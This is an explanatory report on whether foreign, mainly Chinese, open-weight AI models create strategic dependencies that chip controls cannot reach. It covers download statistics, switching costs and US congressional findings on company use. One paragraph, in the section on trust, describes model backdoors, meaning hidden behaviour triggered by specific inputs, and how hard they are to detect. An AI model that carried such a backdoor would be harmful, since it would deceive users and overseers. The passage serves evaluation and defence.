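# Do foreign open-weight AI models create strategic dependencies that hardware controls cannot address?

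## Open weights, dependency and hardware controls explained

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have mostly come from Chinese companies, and businesses, researchers and governments in other countries have built on them. Some American politicians, and some analysts in Europe and India, worry that this reliance gives Beijing leverage over those users. The United States has relied mostly on chip controls in its AI rivalry with China, but a published model is a file that anyone can download. Whether Beijing has this leverage, and whether hardware controls could reduce it, depends a good deal on what exactly a person has after downloading a model.

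### What a user downloads

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turns input text into output text through a very long chain of arithmetic. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is good. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) apply the economist's distinction between a stock and a flow: training needs a fixed pool of chips for some weeks or months, while inference needs more chips with every additional user. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers within days of unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had exceeded its computing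 capacity, according to Scientific American in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve the same model on their own chips.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an external hard drive. Running the model is harder. According to *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026), it needs more than a terabyte of working memory even after compression to four bits per weight (half a byte, so about 1.4 terabytes in all). It therefore has to run on a company's own servers or rented ones. Laptops can run much smaller related models.

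An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient of openness and notes that few developers publish their training data and code. Without those, someone who downloads a model can run and alter it but can't rebuild it or find out what went into it.

Developers usually alter an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data to adapt it to a task. McGill-NLP, a research group in Montreal, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 20 African languages. The result is a derivative model, which can itself be the basis for more derivatives, often under new names. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, complained that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" with no mention of where it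 came from.

Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without having its weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. American companies forbid this in their terms of service, and American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale. It also happens in the other direction. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has disclosed that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in some of the training of its open-weight model Inkling, according to Ferrari. An American model may therefore get some of its abilities from a Chinese model, which may in turn have got some of its own from an American one.

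A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, stays under its developer's control, and users reach it through an account that the developer can cut off. Nobody can remotely disable an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two closed models, and the company had to disable both worldwide, as the Washington Examiner reported in *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026).

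Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They pay a hosting company to run the model, which makes them more dependent on a provider than someone who runs their own copy, but less dependent than someone who uses a closed model available only through its developer.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
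| Who holds the weights | The developer, sometimes a partner | The host, and anyone else who wants them | The user |
| Who can end the use | The developer, or a government with power over it | The host, though the user can move to another | Nobody from a distance |
| Who handles the prompts | The developer or its partner | The host | The user |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The host, or a user with a copy | The user |
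| What still has to come from the developer | Everything | The next version | The next version |

While the Chinese developer hosts the model, the user is as exposed as any customer of a closed model, but the user can switch to another host. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, on the day the weights came out.

The licence matters too, mainly to large companies. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are stricter. A business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. This gives Moonshot a legal claim against the hosts on whom smaller users rely, but not a way to switch the model off.

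### The developers, and who counts as foreign

Five Chinese developers come up again and again:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, in many sizes.
- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, made the R1 model that alarmed stock markets in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. It is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it.
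- MiniMax, another start-up, makes a series of models that had reached M3 by mid-2026.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have competitors abroad. Mistral in France, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States, and a public project in Switzerland have all published weights. In July 2026, Ferrari rated Inkling the strongest Western open-weight model but placed it behind the leading Chinese models.

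Which models count as foreign depends on the country. For the United States they are mainly Chinese, but for Canada or India they also include American models, the best of which are closed. Rohozinski writes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Canadian, European, Japanese and Gulf institutions increasingly rely on American models whose terms are set by companies in California and can be revised by a president. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that Europeans who adopt Chinese weights uncritically would replace one dependency with another, and Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to avoid lock-in to either country. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 19 started from another developer's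 open weights and another 4 combined that approach with training from scratch.

### When reliance becomes leverage

Dependence on foreign suppliers is common and usually harmless. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of when it does matter. Its starting point is that global networks tend to develop hubs. For example, SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international transfers, linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, and a bank would have struggled to arrange such transfers without it. A state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

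In their account, the state needs laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders, as well as position. They argue that the United States could collect information from the companies at the centre of the internet but lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. They think these dynamics are unlikely to appear in markets for ordinary commodities, where many suppliers sell the same thing and no shared network is needed. They also distinguish their theory from an older idea of dependence between two countries, in which one buys a particular good from the other and has no substitute supplier.

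Reliance on a foreign supplier creates leverage, and is therefore a strategic dependency, when substitutes are scarce, switching is difficult or expensive, and a state can direct the supplier. The same test applies to AI models.

The hub version of the theory fits a downloaded model poorly. Once the file is on a user's machine, no traffic passes back through Hangzhou or Beijing, so there is nothing there to watch or block. The nearest thing to a hub is Hugging Face, the American company whose website most developers use to publish weights. The older idea, about a good with no substitute, fits better. Under that idea, dependency depends mainly on what the user will need next.

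Beijing has begun to write rules for directing AI suppliers. On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through an API, which lets a customer's software query a model on the developer's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If officials applied the controls to the best models, foreigners could still use them through an API but could no longer obtain their own copies. That is some way off. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes the outright prohibitions as aimed at narrower things, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Two months earlier, Webster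 (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't settled how to balance them. In July, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech.

### Access, trust and future releases

People who warn about dependence on Chinese models often have different things in mind, and the evidence that would bear on each is different.

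Dependence on access means that a supplier can cut a user off from something the user already relies on. Users of closed models clearly face this. Evidence that users of open weights face it too would be a developer or government disabling copies already downloaded, or a finding that most foreign users reach Chinese models through the developers' own servers. If users carried on undisturbed after a supplier withdrew a model, that would be evidence against it.

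Dependence on trust is exposure to behaviour in a supplied model that the user can't fully check. The worst case is a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Slanted political answers and a tendency to write insecure code would also count as such behaviour. Finding a backdoor in a released model would be conclusive, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. A clean result would be stronger evidence if the testers had first shown that their methods detect backdoors planted by other researchers in models of the same size. Users who have the weights can run the model on an isolated machine, which prevents it from sending their data to China but doesn't make its output any more trustworthy.

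Dependence on future releases means that a supplier decides whether, and on what terms, users get the next model and the products around it. This matters because models quickly become outdated. The relevant evidence is how much it costs to replace one model with another (the switching cost) and how long other developers would need to fill a gap, which Kotasthane and colleagues call the "compensation delay". They argue that if non-Chinese developers caught up within a few months of a Chinese cut-off, Beijing would have given up its position for nothing, but that if catching up took 12 to 18 months, it would have real bargaining power in the meantime, above all over developing countries that had built on Chinese models.

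They compare open-weight models with solar panels, which China has never withheld despite dominating the market, because its gains depended on selling them everywhere. But a solar panel keeps producing power whatever its maker does, while software built on a model needs updates and support. They think this could make lock-in stronger for AI, but also make a premature cut-off more damaging to China, since users would leave for good. In August 2026 they judged that the condition for true lock-in, switching costs high enough to hold customers once the free models stopped, was "not yet met". They also expected graduated restrictions to begin around late 2028. The October draft came two years before that, but it does not yet restrict anyone.

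### Controls on hardware

Chip export controls are legal limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to named countries or firms. The case for the American controls rests on chokepoints. The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) argues that China has excellent engineers but can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants, and that the United States and its allies still control what it lacks. On-chip controls are features built into a chip that report or limit where it is used, who uses it or what they use it for. A simple version would report the chip's location, while a far more ambitious one would refuse to run a particular model.

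Both kinds of control work on physical objects. Kotasthane and colleagues write that chips are traceable and, in economists' terms, rival, meaning that one buyer's chip isn't available to another, while model weights are neither. Ferrari adds that export controls aim to keep chips out of Chinese data centres, and that it is unsettled at best how they would apply to a Chinese model already on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas.

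Hardware controls might still have an effect at two points, because developers need a great many chips to train the next Chinese model and everyone who runs the current one needs chips too. But slowing the next release would not necessarily make users less dependent, since they could end up waiting longer for an update from the same supplier.

### A short chronology

- October 2022: the United States restricts exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and of chipmaking equipment. ChatGPT appears the following month.
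- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, with open weights and a permissive licence. Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, suffers the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history.
- July 16, 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3, which ranks fourth among all models on one widely used index.
- July 27, 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights.

### Two opposed views

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the best case that free weights give the supplier lasting leverage. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, accepts that users can keep a downloaded model forever but argues that they still come to depend on its supplier. A country or company that adopts a Chinese model then fine-tunes it, builds tools around it and trains engineers to work with it, and each of these investments makes it harder to switch. Meanwhile the model goes out of date. The user has to come back for the next release,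 and by then the supplier can set terms, such as a stricter licence or a bundle with Chinese cloud services and chips. Sharma argues that Huawei's telecom equipment gave China influence in the same way, without needing a backdoor.

The House Homeland Security Committee adds that the models would be harder to remove than Huawei's radios were, because nobody knows where all the derivatives have gone. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". On this view, China gains leverage as offices in places like Ohio or Nairobi come to rely on models it gives away, and chip rules don't prevent this because they restrict only what China can buy. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that Chinese factories also use these open models and collect industrial data that improves them, an advantage that limits on training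 chips can't remove.

Sharma does say that the dependency is shallow today, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet locked in. Those who disagree with Sharma think the dependency will stay shallow. More than 230 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which says that open weights prevent customers from being locked into a single provider and that developers lose control of the weights once they release them. The signatories have a financial interest (Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on), but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

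For most of the world, the realistic alternative to a downloaded Chinese model is a rented American one, which a foreign government can switch off. Beijing can at most stop the release of new models, and copies already downloaded would still work as well as before. Their users could carry their data and test questions over to any replacement model, and rival developers could build on the last Chinese release, which is also free to them.

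There is a Chinese precedent for moving off a foreign model. Meinhardt and colleagues recall that many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. DeepSeek released R1 little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Few of the ministries now building on Qwen could train a frontier model themselves, but they would only need to switch to another developer's model.

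## Counts of downloads, derivatives and use

Nobody keeps a register of who runs which open-weight model, so researchers estimate adoption from public data: downloads from Hugging Face, the number of derivative models uploaded there, and the amount of text processed through marketplaces such as OpenRouter. By early 2026, Chinese models were far ahead of other open models on all three measures. It is harder to tell from these figures whether users could easily switch away from them.

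### The Chinese lead

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed count. It covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and the small models that only index or classify text. Each model is assigned to the United States, China or Europe by its developer's headquarters. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, the Chinese total was 97 million and the American total was 177 million.

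Alibaba's models, mainly Qwen, had 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. In February 2026 alone, they had over twice as many as the next eight developers combined. The start-ups behind Kimi, GLM and MiniMax had very few by comparison. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads a month after its November 2025 release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. It had less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

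Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, using the tag uploaders add to name the parent model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only convert a model to another format. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The share built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's models were the most popular, to 4%.

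The figures for actual use come from OpenRouter, which counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens there rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models of each month, so a developer with many moderately popular models can be missing from the data. Llama's share falls to zero in August 2025, which means only that no Llama model made the top ten.

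### What a download count misses

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Many software teams run automated tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly, and each fetch counts as a download. If a bank downloads a model once and serves it to all its staff from its own machines, that counts as only one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but say the other measures show the same trend.

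Another weakness of the download series is that it filters out abnormal spikes up to July 2025 but not afterwards, and China took the lead just as the filtering stopped. The lead is real, since derivatives and OpenRouter traffic moved the same way, but the download figures may exaggerate its size.

Small models also dominate the totals. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models have an even larger share in Hugging Face's own count, which covers every kind of model. Among models of known size, those under a billion weights make up 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion only 1%, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*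 (2026). A model large enough to replace ChatGPT therefore barely affects the totals, even if many people use it.

Stricter counting shrinks China's lead considerably. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs, counted at most one download per user per day, and excluded models more than a year old because outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China's share of downloads was 17.1% and America's was 15.8%. Another table from the same project, which The Decoder reproduced, gives China 44.2% and America 27.9% for 2025.

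The periods differ, and the rule for crediting repackaged models probably does too. When a volunteer group compresses a DeepSeek model to fit on a laptop, the download can count for either the group or DeepSeek. Unaffiliated users and international online groups account for 58% of downloads in the paper but only 21% in the table. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41%. China leads in every version, but its lead ranges from one percentage point in the strictest to sixteen in the loosest.

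### Where American models do well

To get round the small-model problem, Lambert and Brand devised a Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model only with others of its size and age. They sort models into seven size classes. For each class they take the most downloaded models and find the tenth-highest download count at fixed ages, from 7 days after release to 365. A model's score is its own downloads at that age divided by this benchmark:

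$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t)=\frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

The score divides D, the number of downloads of model m after t days, by C₁₀, the tenth-highest count at the same age in its size class b. It uses the tenth-highest count rather than an average because one very popular small model can raise the average about tenfold. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after a week, when the tenth-highest count in its class was 24,000, so it scored about 7.

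Two American models are among those that stand out on this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week, 19 after two weeks and 11 after two months. The Qwen 3.5 model in the same class stayed between about 5 and 7. Among the very largest models, Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month and then fell to 7, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 never reached 1.

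These scores need some discounting, because the class from 100 to 250 billion weights is thin. Its tenth-placed model had 3.5 million downloads in May 2026, against 39 million in the class from 1 to 5 billion, so it takes far fewer downloads to score 20 there. But American models also led four of the seven classes in plain downloads up to that date:

| Billions of weights | Most downloaded model | Developer | Downloads |
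|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 million |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Alibaba | 207 million |
| 7–9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 152 million |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 68 million |
| 50–100 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Meta | 22 million |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 38 million |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 25 million |

An essay on Google's open-weight Gemma 4, reposted by PodRocket, concludes that an American model with competitive test scores and a truly permissive licence now attracts many users. If so, many people run Chinese models because they were the best free models at the time, and would consider an American model of similar quality.

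### Later counts

Qwen's lead kept growing after the ATOM Report. Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads from the start of 2026 to its August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. These counts are reported in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion includes downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. CCPIT describes that figure as a cumulative total, but Fortune (2026) reported it as a six-month total.

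Counts of derivatives vary just as much with the definition. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 models based on Qwen and 82,506 based on Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) puts the Qwen total at more than 170,000 by the end of November, which is about what that daily rate would produce. Alibaba claims over 300,000, but it may be using a looser definition. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen.

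The August report also found that most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. These adaptations do not necessarily show heavy reliance, because they include compressed copies, format conversions and versions tuned for particular chips. AMD, for instance, uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original model of that size. A chipmaker that wants to demonstrate its hardware will convert whichever models are popular, and can convert different ones next year.

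### Open models and all AI

Press reports often confuse shares of open-model use with shares of all AI use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic for all models on OpenRouter, open and closed, over roughly the year to November 2025. Chinese open models handled 13% of the tokens on average, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Open models from elsewhere handled another 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%. Chinese developers could therefore dominate open-model use while most traffic still went to closed, largely American models.

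In the week to November 22, 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, and the six Chinese models among its top nine accounted for 111 trillion, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The three American models in the top nine accounted for 19 trillion, and less popular models for the other 80 trillion or so. A year earlier, the platform had handled 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine. The new figures include both open and closed models, so they can't simply extend the earlier series.

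OpenRouter's figures are also a poor guide to the world market. They exclude use through developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps, as well as models that companies run themselves. Longpre and colleagues considered using the figures but decided against it, partly because they favour models that have no API elsewhere. Counting tokens also favours cheap models. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 has one of $50, so the same money buys about eleven times as many output tokens from the Chinese model. Yicai Global notes that Chinese developers have had trouble turning their traffic into revenue.

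Open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web developers, in June 2026, according to figures in 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Aubakirova and colleagues found a similar share on OpenRouter in late 2025.

### Which models scientists choose

Scientific papers are one of the few places where users state which model they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for model names and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This produced 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. It looked most closely at papers that used a single model family, since a paper comparing many models will tend to include Qwen whatever its authors prefer.

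In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. Of those, 61% used a Chinese family, and 83% of the papers using Chinese families used Qwen. Chinese open-weight models therefore accounted for about 27% of all single-family papers, including those that used closed models. OpenAI's GPT family still accounted for 44%, down from 81% in 2023.

Much of the use of Chinese models is in China. Dunivin estimated the probability that a 2026 paper would use a Chinese open model, adjusting for the paper's date and field. It was 37% when the first or last author worked at a Chinese institution and 9% when the paper had no visible link to China. Papers without such a link used other open models twice as often as Chinese ones, but their estimated probability of using a Chinese one was up from 0.3% in 2023.

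The geographic part of the study is its weakest. Dunivin could identify the authors' country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone. The study also under-represents the newest models, because papers appear months after the research is done.

### How long a lead lasts

Developers based 44% of new derivatives on Meta's Llama and other models in August 2024, but 11% by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta had 37% of open-model tokens in January 2025, but none of its models were in the top ten by August. DeepSeek took over, with 76% in June 2025, but its share had fallen to 31% by January 2026, when a Xiaomi model released the previous month had 27%. According to Hugging Face, active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

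Llama's decline is the closest thing so far to a test of dependence on future releases. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but few people adopted it, and by the start of 2026 Meta had stopped updating and supporting its Llama models, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Qwen users would be in much the same position if Alibaba stopped releasing models. Llama developers who wanted something newer switched to another family, mostly Qwen. The old Llama models still worked and remained the most downloaded Western ones.

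But a person who starts a new derivative is choosing a base model afresh, so the fall in Llama's share doesn't show that anyone who had already built on Llama found it easy to move. OpenRouter's data come closer to recording actual switches. Aubakirova and colleagues infer "low switching friction" from how quickly new models gain traffic there, though OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that offers hundreds of models in one place.

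Qwen's popularity may also last longer than Llama's did. Qwen has accounted for at least 40% of new derivatives since May 2025, and its share has grown. Hugging Face calls it "embedded in the default workflow" of developers, and the state-run Global Times quotes the passage approvingly (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Interconnects expects Qwen's advantage to take a year or more to unwind.

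Llama's users could leave because a good free replacement already existed, and it came from another country. Since mid-2025, much of the movement at the top of OpenRouter's open-model rankings has been from one Chinese model to another. Being able to switch between Chinese models protects users if Alibaba or DeepSeek changes its terms, but not if Beijing restricts all Chinese models at once.

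## What companies run, where it came from and what replacing it costs

How hard a model is to replace depends largely on what a company has built around it, which download counts don't record. The most detailed evidence from inside companies is in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that two US House committees published on November 20, 2026. It covers three American firms that use Chinese models: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

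### What the companies told Congress

Over seven months, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China reviewed company documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and to DoorDash in July. All three companies briefed the committees' staff.

Airbnb adapts Alibaba's Qwen models and runs them on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Heavy use doesn't necessarily make a model hard to replace. If staff only skim the summaries to see what a call was about, many other models would be good enough.

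DoorDash uses a wider range. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That is a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, and one modest project could cost that much. The count of 25 therefore suggests a lot of experimenting but doesn't show how much DoorDash relies on any of them.

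Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba has no contract with Airbnb to cancel. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that, without such payments, spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

The committee chairmen write in their foreword that replacing models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work". That fits DoorDash's one embedded model, but DoorDash said it could drop most of the rest far faster. Still, a count of uses doesn't measure their importance, and the model that takes longest to replace could be the one that matters most to the business.

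DoorDash could also keep running its existing copy during the six months of engineering needed to prepare a replacement. The US government is more likely than the Chinese government to impose a hard deadline on an American company. In their July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) asked for any plans to replace Chinese models, and mentioned "legal restrictions" as one reason the company might need them. They noted that in June the Defense Department (now the Department of War) had listed Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, as a Chinese military company. The listing doesn't stop private firms from using Moonshot's models, but the Treasury secretary had also said that the administration might consider sanctions or trade restrictions on Chinese firms that copy American models on a large scale.

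### How far to trust the answers

The committees describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three had already attracted attention for using Chinese models, so the sample can't show how common such use is. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap", a remark quoted in Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, and a DoorDash co-founder had posted online about using Kimi.

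The chairmen had also declared a view before they saw the evidence. In April, the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), included the charge that the two firms' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Seven months later, in the headline of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committee accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Smalley (2026) asked the three firms for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, but none immediately responded, so the public knows their answers mainly through the chairmen's account.

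DoorDash was under investigation for using Chinese models, so it had reason to say that it could drop them quickly. Its figures are also estimates rather than the record of an actual move. All three firms have strong software teams. A hospital or ministry that hired a contractor to build its system and no longer employs the people who understood it would probably need longer.

### Companies that have already switched

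Some companies have replaced one model with another, but the best-known recent cases are moves towards Chinese models. DoorDash's internal AI code reviewer used to run on two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In July 2026 the company said it had switched to an American frontier model for harder tasks and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for routine ones. DoorDash found that the new combination did better on DashBench, its own coding test, and cost less. Its researchers said that both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 beat the earlier models, according to Quartz (2026).

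Lindy, a start-up, dropped Anthropic entirely for DeepSeek's V4 model. CFi.CN's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026) reports the switch and says that most companies don't replace everything and use different models for different tasks. A company that divides its work this way can change one model without touching the others.

These moves suggest that firms like DoorDash and Lindy can manage the engineering, but both switched to models that cost them less. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang described the Moonshot model as "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026). A company forced off Chinese models would do similar engineering and could get a higher bill or a worse product.

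### What makes a model hard to replace

Part of the work of replacing a model is rewriting prompts, the instructions that a company's software sends with each request. Models differ in how they interpret instructions and lay out their answers. If a booking system requires dates in one format and the new model writes them in another, bookings fail until someone fixes the prompt or the software.

A company that has fine-tuned its old model will usually have to fine-tune the new one as well. It can reuse the training examples if it kept them, though it may have to redo some that the old model wrote. It can't copy the changes that fine-tuning made to the old model's weights, because those changes only work with those weights.

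A company replacing a model also has to check that the new one does the job well enough. This evaluation is quick when each question has a known answer and slow when people have to read and judge long conversations. The serving software, which loads the model onto chips and passes requests to it, may also need changes if the new model needs more memory or has an unusual design.

The last part of the switching cost is lost performance. The company pays the other costs once, but if the replacement is worse, the loss continues for as long as the company uses it.

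A made-up example with invented figures shows how much these costs can vary. Suppose a company uses the same Qwen model for two jobs. In the first, the model sorts restaurant reviews by topic using a short prompt, and the company can test it on 500 reviews that people have already sorted correctly. In the second, a fine-tuned version answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds, and several other programs depend on the exact format of its output. A day of an engineer's time costs the company $1,000.

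| Cost of switching | Sorting reviews | Answering customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | 2 days | 15 days |
| Fine-tuning again | None | 30 days |
| Evaluation | 2 days | 45 days |
| Serving software | 1 day | 30 days |
| Total labour | 5 days, or $5,000 | 120 days, or $120,000 |
| Lost performance | Negligible | $365,000 a year |

One engineer could replace the review sorter in a week, while two engineers would need about 12 weeks to replace the customer assistant. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and the new model performs worse, passing an additional 2% of them to human staff at $5 each, the 200 extra conversations would cost the company $1,000 a day. Over a year, that would be about three times what it spent on the engineers.

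The second job is harder to move because of what surrounds the model, since the weights are nearly the same in both jobs. A company can do some of the work of moving in advance by keeping its training examples, writing good tests and making its software work with several models. When DoorDash changed its code reviewer, it could compare the candidates using DashBench, which it already had.

A company can't do much in advance about lost performance, which depends on the models that other developers offer. In the independent ranking that the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company leaving Qwen could instead rent a better closed American model, but it would usually pay more and would no longer have its own copy. If an equally good open model were available elsewhere, the company in the example would avoid the $365,000 and pay only for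 the engineering.

### Composer 2 and its missing label

Anysphere, by contrast, heavily modified a Chinese model and sold the result under its own name. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model for Cursor. Anysphere presented it as a new Cursor model and didn't mention Moonshot in the launch materials, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. An independent developer then found that Anysphere had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was "a miss" not to have mentioned this from the start.

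In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Airbnb and DoorDash had no such arrangement.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The team chose it after testing models on their knowledge of programming and their ability to predict Anysphere's own code and keep track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently they would run. The team then trained Kimi further on a large dataset made up mostly of code. Next, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training strengthened behaviour that led to good results.

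In a post that Dataconomy reproduced, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model came from the base. By that figure, Anysphere's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

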